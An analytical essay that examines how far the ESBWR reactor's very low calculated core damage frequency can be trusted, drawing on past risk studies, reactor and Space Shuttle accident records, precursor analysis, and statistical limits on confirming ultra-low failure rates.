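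GE did not estimate how often earthquakes would cause core damage. It assessed how much stronger than the design earthquake the shaking would have to be to endanger the plant. The ESBWR's design earthquake has a ground acceleration of 0.5g, half the acceleration due to gravity. At 1.67 times that, or 0.84g, engineers should be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 5%. GE calculated exactly 0.84g for all 12 sequences in which seismic damage to the safety systems leads to core damage, because it had assumed that value for the components. Whoever builds the plant has to check that the real components meet it.

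The NRC doesn't expect earthquakes to add significantly to the risk, but a plant could pass this test and still have an earthquake risk larger than the headline figure. If shaking of 0.84g occurred at a site once in a million years and damaged the core in 5% of cases, earthquakes would add 5×10⁻⁸ per year, three times the headline CDF.

### Scenarios missing from the model

At a meeting in April 2006, George Apostolakis called the PRA "necessarily incomplete", and GE's lead analyst agreed that "unknown unknowns" remained. The NRC later found in its review that GE had not estimated, in the third revision, how often workers might accidentally drain water from the vessel during an outage. GE added these accidents to the fourth revision, and they now account for about 30% of the shutdown CDF from plant faults.

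An omission of that size would not have changed the overall conclusion. It was also relatively easy to notice because the industry had records of such events at existing plants, but a scenario without a precedent would be harder to find.

The staff also noticed that workers would have to decide how many depressurisation valves to keep available during an outage. GE had not modelled a mistake in that decision, and the staff believed that conventional methods couldn't model it. GE instead changed the operating rules to require six of the eight valves to be ready to open automatically until workers remove the vessel's lid. This made the scenario less of a concern without giving it a probability.

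The 2006 version also excluded harmful actions by operators, such as switching off a system the plant needs, as opposed to failures to act. The NRC's final evaluation lists such actions, along with rare or new initiating events, among the parts of shutdown risk where the modelling is "least complete or nonexistent". It warns that they could become important and raise the CDF.

The PRA also leaves out sabotage, although the NRC separately reviewed the plant's protection against the impact of a large aircraft. Sabotage would be hard to include. Multiplying the probabilities of several failures makes sense when chance determines whether they coincide, but a saboteur could choose a minimal cut set and cause all the failures in it.

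GE assumed that even the strongest hurricanes could not significantly damage the buildings that house the main safety equipment. The NRC's staff asked why the probability was zero, and whether a design or construction flaw might leave a building weaker than intended. GE replied by comparing the forces the buildings were designed for with the forces it expected, but the staff found this answer unacceptable. GE then supplied curves from a published paper showing the chance of damage at different wind speeds, but couldn't answer questions about their basis. The staff contacted the paper's author, learned that the curves came from actual hurricane damage to concrete buildings, and accepted that severe damage was extremely unlikely. That conclusion may well be right, but for a time GE's model used a probability of zero that GE could not justify.

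New equipment can also fail in new ways. After a pipe break, heat exchangers called passive containment condensers remove heat by turning steam back into water. Radiation splits some of the water into hydrogen and oxygen, which the steam carries into the condensers. These gases stay behind when the steam condenses, and GE's analysis showed that they could build up to combustible concentrations. GE designed the condensers to withstand an explosion and added igniters and catalysts to limit the gas. Existing US boiling water reactors have no such condensers, so GE could not have used their failure records to estimate how often these gases would cause trouble.

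### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to account for such errors in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. Their main example was the argument that particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. They pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

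P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The published figure supplies only P(X | A). The engineer who was 99% sure of the ESBWR's figure applied the same rule, with a 1% chance that the true CDF was 1×10⁻⁴ per year. If the chance of so serious a flaw is only 1 in 1,000, the result is

0.999 × (1.65×10⁻⁸) + 0.001 × (1×10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.2×10⁻⁷ per year

The second term is 1×10⁻⁷, six times the headline figure, even though the analyst is 99.9% sure that the PRA is sound. The possibility that the PRA overestimates the risk can't offset this. A frequency can't be negative, so the true value can be at most 1.65×10⁻⁸ below the calculated one, but it can be thousands of times that amount above it.

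The second term is the product of two guesses. Nobody measured the 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw or the risk of 10⁻⁴ that would follow from it, so the sum combines them with the result of a detailed calculation. To test how much the guesses matter, the table varies them and gives the second term as a multiple of the headline figure.

| Chance of a serious flaw | True CDF 10⁻⁴ if flawed | True CDF 10⁻⁵ if flawed | True CDF 10⁻⁶ if flawed |
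|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

The reply is partly right, because the second term isn't always larger. If the ESBWR would still be as safe as the best existing plants, with a CDF of 10⁻⁶, even if its analysis were badly flawed, then a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw hardly matters. This optimism has some basis, because the water above the core would still flow down by gravity even if the arithmetic were wrong.

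But 10⁻⁴ does have some basis. When GE assumed that only the safety-related systems worked, its results for plant faults, fires and floods added up to about 1.5×10⁻⁴ per year. That total is probably too high, because the fire and flood models were pessimistic. Even so, an unmodelled cause that disabled all the backup equipment could plausibly raise the risk to near that level.

The chance of such a flaw is harder to estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the rate at which journals retract scientific papers as a rough guide, but a journal paper is very different from a PRA of more than 10,000 pages that a regulator has spent years reviewing. The NRC asked GE more than 300 questions about it. Omitting accidental draining was a much smaller error than the 6,000-fold one in the example. Small errors like this are somewhat reassuring, but they are weak evidence against a large error that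 the reviewers also missed.

If a flaw would mean a CDF of 10⁻⁴, its probability has to be below about 1 in 6,000 for the second term to be smaller than the headline figure. Justifying that much confidence in any analysis of a reactor that nobody has built would take a great deal of evidence. Leaving out the second term is also a guess, because it sets the probability of a serious flaw at zero. With the 1-in-1,000 guess, the estimate would go from one accident in 60 million reactor-years to one in about nine million, which is still more than 800 times better than the NRC's goal for core damage.

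## Have earlier risk figures held up against experience?

One way to estimate how often PRAs contain serious flaws is to compare older ones with what happened afterwards. The NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, allows the longest comparison. It was the first modern PRA of commercial reactors, and it estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

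### The Reactor Safety Study

WASH-1400 drew heavy criticism, and in 1977 the NRC set up a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees but not the numbers. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. For example, the study probably underestimated common-cause failures, but it also gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident. The panel was sure that the study's error bounds were much too narrow, though it couldn't say by how much.

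The report notes in a footnote that one panel member, Frank von Hippel, also questioned whether a PRA could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt is well below the limit set by experience. His doubt applies to the ESBWR's figure, which is well below that limit.

The industry's Electric Power Research Institute was more confident. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, it concluded that WASH-1400 had underestimated the risk by less than a factor of four, if at all, and had more likely overestimated it. The NRC largely sided with the panel. It withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report*, dated 18 January 1979.

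Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted. WASH-1400 had listed transients, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk, and all three played a part in the accident. The Lewis panel had complained six months earlier that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect these findings. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits WASH-1400 with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident.

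WASH-1400's ranking of accidents was useful, but its estimate of how often a core would go without emergency water left out an important cause. The control room's instruments were too poor for the operators to diagnose the problem, as Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

At Fukushima, the PRA was much less helpful. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated a core damage frequency of about one in a million reactor-years at full power, according to the National Research Council. TEPCO's analysts considered only faults inside the plant. They also modelled each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor that lost power could get it from its neighbour. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out power to several reactors at once, and three cores melted.

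The accident didn't contradict TEPCO's figure, which excluded tsunamis. But anyone who took 1×10⁻⁶ for the whole risk of core damage at Fukushima was badly misled. The ESBWR's headline figure has a similarly narrow scope, although the reactor's passive systems can work for three days without the kind of generators the tsunami disabled.

Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times WASH-1400's estimate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, so the early rate was about ten times the estimate. This is only a rough test, since WASH-1400 covered American reactors and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design.

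### One accident in 3,839 reactor-years

George Apostolakis, who had questioned GE's analysts in 2006, later became an NRC commissioner. Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, compared the American accident record with the PRAs of American plants:

| Method | Mean core damage frequency per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting accidents | 2.6×10⁻⁴ | One event in 3,839 reactor-years |
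| PRA | 4.7×10⁻⁵ | Estimates for 61 units |

The rate from counting is more than five times the average PRA estimate. But a single accident leaves a lot of uncertainty, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the counted rate are 1.4×10⁻⁵ and 7.8×10⁻⁴, so the PRA average is well inside the range. If 4.7×10⁻⁵ had been the true rate all along, the chance of at least one accident in 3,839 reactor-years would have been

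1 − e^(−3,839 × 4.7×10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The American record therefore gives only weak evidence that the PRAs are too optimistic.

Apostolakis had a different objection. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes exchangeability, meaning that past and present reactors are alike enough for the record of one to serve as evidence about the other. He gave the example of an astronaut about to fly after five similar missions, one of which failed. If the missions are exchangeable, the astronaut faces the same risk whether the first or the fifth mission failed. But most of us would rather fly if the failure came first, because the engineers may have since found and fixed its cause.

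His other example was a US president's risk of assassination. Assassins killed four presidents between 1789 and 2000, which gives a risk of 0.019 per year, 48 times a firefighter's risk of dying on the job. Apostolakis argued that a modern president does not face this risk, because the presidents of 1865 or 1901 are not exchangeable with today's. Likewise, American reactors changed after Three Mile Island. The NRC tightened its rules, plants improved their training, and the industry set up an organisation to monitor its own performance.

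He concluded that PRAs use current knowledge to assess possible accidents and inform decisions, and that they "do not 'predict' the future". This fits the view that a core damage frequency is a degree of belief. It also weakens the claim that the ESBWR is the safest design, because the lowest calculated frequency then reflects the analysts' knowledge as well as the reactor.

PRAs also have to assume exchangeability. An analyst uses the record of older valves in older plants to estimate how often a new valve will stick. This assumption is usually safer for a valve than for a whole reactor, because valves change less and there have been many more valve failures to study. It is least safe for equipment without close predecessors, such as the ESBWR's passive containment condensers.

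### The world record

Several researchers have used accidents worldwide, which gives them more data but requires them to treat very different reactors as alike. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. At that rate, 400 reactors would average about one core melt a decade, with a one-in-three chance of having none in a given decade. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, report that almost all statistical studies have found that PRAs dramatically underestimate the risk.

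The strength of this evidence depends on the PRA figure. The table shows the probability of three or more core melts in 15,000 reactor-years, assuming every reactor has the same constant rate and Fukushima counts as one accident.

| Core melts per reactor-year | Expected number | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 1.5 | 19% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ (WASH-1400) | 0.75 | 4% |
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.05% |
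| 1×10⁻⁶ | 0.015 | About one in two million |

The operating record is little evidence against a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) takes as the most conservative PRA figure. But it rules out an average rate of 10⁻⁶ for the reactors that have operated.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, tested the much lower figures that vendors give for new designs. He counted eight reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years, or one in every 1,906. He counted the three Fukushima reactors separately and included smaller accidents in France and East Germany that Benjamin and colleagues leave out.

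Raju began by treating all accident rates as equally plausible and then updated on the record with Bayes' theorem. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a claimed rate λ₀ is approximately

(λ₀T)^(n+1) ÷ (n+1)!

as long as λ₀T is small. For Westinghouse's AP1000, λ₀ is 5.09×10⁻⁷. Even with Fukushima counted as a single accident, so that n = 6, the probability is about 3×10⁻¹⁹. Raju then allowed safety to improve by up to 50-fold since the first commercial reactors, and the probability rose to only 1×10⁻¹².

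None of the eight reactors was an AP1000, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The AP1000's figure would be a 1,000-fold improvement on the observed rate, and the ESBWR's would be an improvement of about 32,000-fold. Raju's limit of 50 nearly rules out both before he considers any accidents. His calculation shows that the existing fleet was never as safe as vendors say their new designs are, which few vendors would dispute. It also shows how large an improvement they are claiming, and for a reactor that nobody has operated, the main evidence of that improvement is the PRA itself.

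We also can't tell from the record how much safety has improved. Benjamin and colleagues counted two core melts in the first 4,000 reactor-years and one in the next 11,000, which suggests that the rate fell by a factor of more than five. But even if the rate had never changed, there would be an 18% chance of at least two of the three accidents happening in the first 4,000 reactor-years. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately removes most of the apparent improvement. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning from past accidents, depending on the database they used.

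### What could count against a PRA?

The sociologist John Downer thinks that experts explain away each accident in turn. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, identifies four defences of risk assessment:

- The assessment didn't fail, because the event was worse than anything the plant had to withstand.
- The failure isn't relevant elsewhere, because other countries have better reactors or regulators.
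- The assessment was sound, but people broke the rules.
- The assessment was flawed, but experts have now fixed it.

Downer accepts that each defence can be partly true, and that scientists shouldn't drop a theory at the first contrary result, since someone who measures the boiling point of water as 98 °C probably has a faulty thermometer. But he objects that the four defences together can protect risk assessment from being refuted by any accident. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) extended the criticism to a new reactor design, the AP1000.

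Apostolakis combines two of these defences, saying that today's reactors are different and that the industry has fixed the known faults. He has good reasons for both, but if the changes made after each accident always make the old record irrelevant, no number of accidents could show that PRAs are too optimistic.

One answer is to judge the analysts' methods along with the reactors. After an accident, engineers can change every valve and procedure while analysts keep searching for scenarios in the same way. If accidents keep happening in ways that PRAs left out, that is evidence against the next PRA too, even for a new reactor. The missing factor was poor instruments at Three Mile Island, harmful actions by operators at Chernobyl, and a tsunami that affected several reactors at Fukushima. Analysts can add each of these to their models afterwards, but that doesn't show the list is complete.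 The 2006 version of the ESBWR's PRA still excluded harmful actions by operators, 20 years after Chernobyl.

Three accidents are too few to estimate how often PRAs miss something important. They are also a biased sample, because if a plant has guarded against the scenarios in its PRA, most of the accidents it does have should be ones the PRA missed. Still, they make it hard to argue that the chance of missing something important is negligible.

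Analysts can also check some of a PRA's predictions without waiting for a core to melt. Its event trees and fault trees imply how often the grid will fail, a relief valve will stick or a backup pump will not start. Many of these events happen every year in a fleet of hundreds of reactors. If they happen ten times as often as the model implies, the model is wrong, regardless of any changes the industry makes afterwards.

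### Near misses

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as operators at Three Mile Island would 18 months later. The reactor was at low power and the operators found the problem in time, so the core was unharmed. Events like this, which go part of the way towards a severe accident, are called precursors.

Precursor analysis uses these events to estimate the core damage frequency. Analysts take whatever failed as given and calculate the probability p that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. They then add up the probabilities and divide by the operating time:

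CDF ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) ÷ reactor-years

Suppose that in 1,000 reactor-years there was one event with a 5% chance of core damage and 20 events with a 0.1% chance each. The estimated core damage frequency is (0.05 + 0.02) ÷ 1,000, or 7×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, even though no core was damaged.

In the first large American study, published in 1982, Minarick and Kukielka used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a frequency of severe core damage between 1.7×10⁻³ and 4.5×10⁻³ per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's figure. At that rate, there would have been between 6 and 17 core damage accidents in the 3,839 reactor-years of Apostolakis's comparison, instead of one. Either American plants became much safer after 1979, or the estimate was too high, or both.

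The NRC has since built its own risk model of every American plant, and its precursor programme uses these models. The programme counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage, given what failed, was at least one in a million.

The method has the advantage of starting from real events, including combinations that nobody had predicted. But the probability that the remaining safeguards fail still comes from a model. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats core melts as smaller incidents that escalated, and also takes its starting estimates from engineering judgement. Precursors therefore test the early steps of an accident sequence better than the last one, as would incidents with AI systems.

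### The Space Shuttle

Reactor accidents are so rare that a poor estimate of their frequency can go uncorrected for decades. Risk estimates for the Space Shuttle could be tested sooner. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out the difference in his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, as Big Think recounts. He also noted that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed.

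Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The chance of losing a Shuttle by then was 1 in 4,000 by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers'. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the final record was two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

The managers' number did not come from a PRA, so its failure is weak evidence about the method. NASA later built a detailed PRA of the Shuttle, and *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used it to recalculate the risk of earlier flights with the knowledge gained over 30 years. The result for the first flight was 1 in 12. A news report reproduced on collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

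These estimates also come from a model, and they may be too high. With a 1-in-10 risk on every flight, the chance of the 24 successful flights before Challenger would have been only 8%. NASA may have been lucky, or the hindsight model may give too much weight to accidents already known when it was built.

Hamlin found that the risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell by about 40% after the redesign that followed Challenger, then rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. It fell again by about 35% after Columbia. Successful flights made the Shuttle safer only when NASA learned what was dangerous and changed it. The Freon change also shows that a record can become less relevant because a system gets worse.

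### Different analysts, different numbers

If a PRA measured a property of the system, separate teams should get similar results. Early estimates of the Shuttle's risk ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000 per flight, a nearly 300-fold spread. Later PRAs gave closer figures, between 1 in 90 and 1 in 234. The analyses differed in detail, and the Shuttle changed between some of them, so not all of the spread is disagreement about the same vehicle.

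Near-identical reactors provide another comparison. Lochbaum (2000), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, gives three American examples:

| Plants with the same design | Difference between their PRAs |
|---|---|
| Wolf Creek and Callaway | 10 to 20 times for some events |
| Sequoyah and Watts Bar | 13 times overall, later 2 times |
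| Indian Point 2 and 3 | More than 25% overall |

Some of these differences may be real. Apostolakis lists the Indian Point PRAs as evidence that even sister reactors have different sources of risk, because sites, procedures and supporting equipment vary. But Watts Bar and Sequoyah had the same owner and design, and most of the 13-fold difference disappeared after recalculation. This suggests an analyst's choices can change a CDF severalfold, even for a familiar type of reactor.

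Lochbaum also says that the backup shutdown system in GE's reactors had proved much less reliable than the PRAs indicated. The ESBWR's version works differently, but its failure is part of the largest single accident sequence in GE's model.

### Allowing for what the analysts missed

In *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, NASA specialists Everett and Dezfuli (2016) call the calculated risk of a new spacecraft "scant evidence" of its actual risk. They instead estimated the Falcon 9 rocket's reliability from its record of 18 successes and one failure, together with the rate at which earlier rockets had improved. Their best estimate was 94% for the next flight and 95% by the 40th.

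This estimate turned out to be too pessimistic. Although one Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad in 2016, the rocket made more than 300 successful flights in a row before its next failure in flight, in 2024. SpaceX had traced the first in-flight failure to a faulty strut and stopped using that type, so the flights before and after that failure were not exchangeable. Estimates based on a short record can also be badly wrong, sometimes because they are too pessimistic.

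Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much a PRA of a new system typically misses. They reran the Shuttle's final PRA without what NASA had learned from the Challenger and Columbia accidents. Just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown. They also compared the early failure rates of other rockets with estimates of those rockets' risk from known causes.

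| System | Initial risk compared with known risks |
|---|---|
| Delta | About equal |
| Atlas | 3 times |
| Space Shuttle | 5 times |
| Molniya and Soyuz | 10 times |

The Delta did best because its designers started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that failed. Soviet engineers developed the Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure. For all these vehicles, the total risk fell by half after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed the problems that failures revealed.

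Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for unknown risks to the calculated risk of any new system. The margin is about equal to the calculated risk for a careful project with familiar technology, about four times that risk for a project with new technology, time pressure and competing priorities, and nine times at worst. Adding one to four times the calculated figure for the ESBWR would raise its core damage frequency from one in 60 million reactor-years to between one in 30 million and one in 12 million (3.3×10⁻⁸ to 8.3×10⁻⁸ per reactor-year).

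This would be a modest correction, but it assumes that unknown risks shrink in proportion to known ones. Benjamin and colleagues argue that they often do, because a measure against one danger can protect against others. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began inspecting Shuttles in orbit for damage from foam, which also helped against damage from tiny meteoroids. The ESBWR's gravity-driven cooling offers similarly broad protection.

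Other improvements are narrower, such as a backup for one particular accident sequence. These can lower the CDF but do little about sequences missing from the model. If the missing sequences have a total frequency of 1×10⁻⁶ per year, including them would raise WASH-1400's estimate by only 2%, too little to notice, but would make the ESBWR's about 60 times higher. WASH-1400's estimate was about 3,000 times the ESBWR's figure of 1.65×10⁻⁸. Even if WASH-1400 was off by only a factor of four, that gives little reason to expect such a small error in the ESBWR's figure.

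## How much failure-free operation would confirm such a figure?

The most direct check on the ESBWR's figure would be to build ESBWRs, run them and count the accidents. Even a record with no accidents would support a very low rate only if it were long enough.

### The rule of three

If core damage happens at a constant rate r, the chance of T reactor-years without it is e^(−rT). If r is high, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

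e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/T

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/T after T years without a failure. For separate trials, the bound is about 3/n after n tests without a failure. Confirming a claimed accident rate therefore takes failure-free operation for about three times the average interval between accidents implied by that rate.

| Claimed core damage frequency | Clean reactor-years needed | Time for 400 identical reactors |
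|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁴ (NRC goal) | 30,000 | 75 years |
| 1×10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7,500 years |
| 1.65×10⁻⁸ (ESBWR) | 180 million | 450,000 years |

The whole industry has far less experience than that. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Age Distribution* lists the world's running reactors by age, and their ages add up to about 13,600 reactor-years. Reactors that have closed add several thousand more. Raju counted 15,247 reactor-years in 2014, and another 400 or so a year since then brings the total to roughly 20,000. That is about one nine-thousandth of what it would take to confirm the ESBWR's figure. Even if all those reactors had been ESBWRs and none had ever had an accident, the upper bound on core damage frequency would be 1.5×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, slightly above the NRC's goal.

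Even if the ESBWR's true rate were exactly 1.65×10⁻⁸, the fleet would have only a 5% chance of completing 180 million reactor-years without core damage. For a 90% chance of passing this test, the true rate would have to be about 30 times lower than GE Hitachi calculated.

### What a clean record does to belief

The rule of three ignores everything we knew about the reactor beforehand. Bayes' theorem takes it into account, by starting from a prior (a set of beliefs about the rate before seeing the record) and updating it. A convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average rate of a/b. After T years without a failure, the average becomes

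a ÷ (b + T)

The analyst's prior counts for as much as b years of observation. If b is 60 million, a thousand clean years change almost nothing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used this model to work out what an observer can conclude from testing a program that doesn't fail. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and the program runs for T hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before the test that the program will run that long.

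The prior can greatly affect an estimate even when the claim is modest. American reactors had no large early releases of radioactivity in 3,839 reactor-years. Apostolakis estimated the frequency of such releases, and his 95th percentile was 1.2×10⁻⁴ per year, while the rule of three gives 7.8×10⁻⁴. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the same result as the rule of three, so the more than sixfold difference comes from his more optimistic prior.

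Suppose 400 ESBWRs run for 75 years without core damage, for a total of 30,000 reactor-years. An optimist and a sceptic both consider three possible rates of core damage. The optimist starts out 98% sure of GE Hitachi's figure, and the sceptic thinks all three are equally likely. To update on this record, both multiply the probability they gave each rate r by e^(−rT), the chance of no core damage in T reactor-years at that rate, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

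| True core damage frequency | Optimist before | Optimist after | Sceptic before | Sceptic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65×10⁻⁸ | 98% | 98.97% | 33.3% | 49.5% |
| 1×10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.98% | 33.3% | 48.0% |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 1% | 0.05% | 33.3% | 2.5% |
| Average rate | 1.0×10⁻⁶ | 7.6×10⁻⁸ | 3.4×10⁻⁵ | 3.0×10⁻⁶ |

Both now largely dismiss 1×10⁻⁴, and their average rates have fallen more than tenfold. But the sceptic still finds 1×10⁻⁶ about as likely as 1.65×10⁻⁸, because either rate would almost certainly have produced the same clean record. The optimist still finds the lower rate about 100 times more likely than 1×10⁻⁶, and was nearly that confident at the start. Their averages now differ by a factor of 39, up from 33. The fleet would have to run for about 7,500 years to make 1×10⁻⁶ look as doubtful as 1×10⁻⁴ does now.

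### Using the worst prior

Neither analyst could easily defend the exact percentages in the table. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on such details. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst states only what she is prepared to defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence in the claim.

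Suppose she has confidence θ that the rate is at most g, and wants to show that it is below some looser limit p. The worst prior puts θ exactly at g, the highest rate her statement allows, and all her remaining doubt just above p, where a clean record does the least to refute it. After T clean years, her confidence that the rate is below p is at least

θe^(−gT) ÷ [θe^(−gT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

If an assessor can defend 90% prior confidence that the core damage frequency is below 1×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, she needs about 7,500 reactor-years without core damage to be 95% confident that it is below 1×10⁻⁴. The rule of three, which uses no prior, would require 30,000, so her prior replaces three-quarters of the operating experience.

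Prior confidence helps much less with the ESBWR's own figure. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most 1.65×10⁻⁸, no amount of failure-free operation will raise her guaranteed confidence in that limit above 90%, because the true rate might be just above it, at 1.66×10⁻⁸. Even for a limit ten times higher, reaching 95% confidence would take five million failure-free reactor-years.

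The worst prior also depends on the question. Doubt just above p most reduces confidence that the rate is below p, but doubt near 1/T raises the average rate more. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that if an analyst finds the worst prior for one question and reuses it for another, any error will be optimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out worst cases for the chance that a program will run without failure in future.

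### Two classic results on software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to take over flight controls. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Testing one copy, the average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate. With the same number of reactors as copies, the ESBWR's figure implies an average wait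 about 50 times longer.

Fixing bugs during the test and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to turn up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure probability by less. A repair can also introduce a new bug.

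Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 16 days. A reactor's emergency shutdown software also acts rarely, so engineers can simulate many years of demands quickly. But they have to know what real demands will look like, and software tests don't show whether the pipes and valves will work.

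Another way to try to shorten the testing is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs, or 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. If they aren't, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour. But to show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test for as long as they would to test the whole system.

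A moderately long test can even be misleading. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers who tested for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still tend to make mistakes on the same ones. The ESBWR's PRA has the same difficulty with common-cause failures.

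Building the system from parts with good records helps only if the model of how they fit together is right, and that model may contain a design error. Littlewood and Strigini also considered the developers' record. If a team's method has succeeded n times out of n, and we had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Combining a good team, a long test and separate versions is better than having only one of them, but they judged the gain small compared with the gap.

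Regulators have mostly accepted this. Draft British guidance from 1991 said that nuclear analysts should never assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but says it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Proof, simplicity and similarity

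Confidence can also come from sources other than testing. We know that water flows downhill without observing 180 million reactor-years of operation. Engineers can also prove properties of a design, keep it simple enough to understand, or change a trusted design only slightly. These are all reasons to start with a strong prior, and Littlewood and Strigini accept them in principle. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue for designing life-critical systems with few interacting components, so that proofs and reliability calculations become manageable.

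Proof could help most, because a program with no faults has a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose an engineer can justify 90% confidence that a program is faultless, but assumes nothing about how often it would fail if it had faults. After any clean period, the chance of another clean period of the same length is at least 97%, even with the worst prior. For an observer who starts from ignorance, it is 50%. Over a much longer future period, however, the guaranteed minimum falls towards the engineer's original 90%.

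A proof also applies to a mathematical description of the system. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce errors in the proofs themselves, and computer checking has done much of that. They worried more that the description might not match the real world. If the ESBWR's two control system manufacturers were given the same wrong requirement, each could prove that its software met it.

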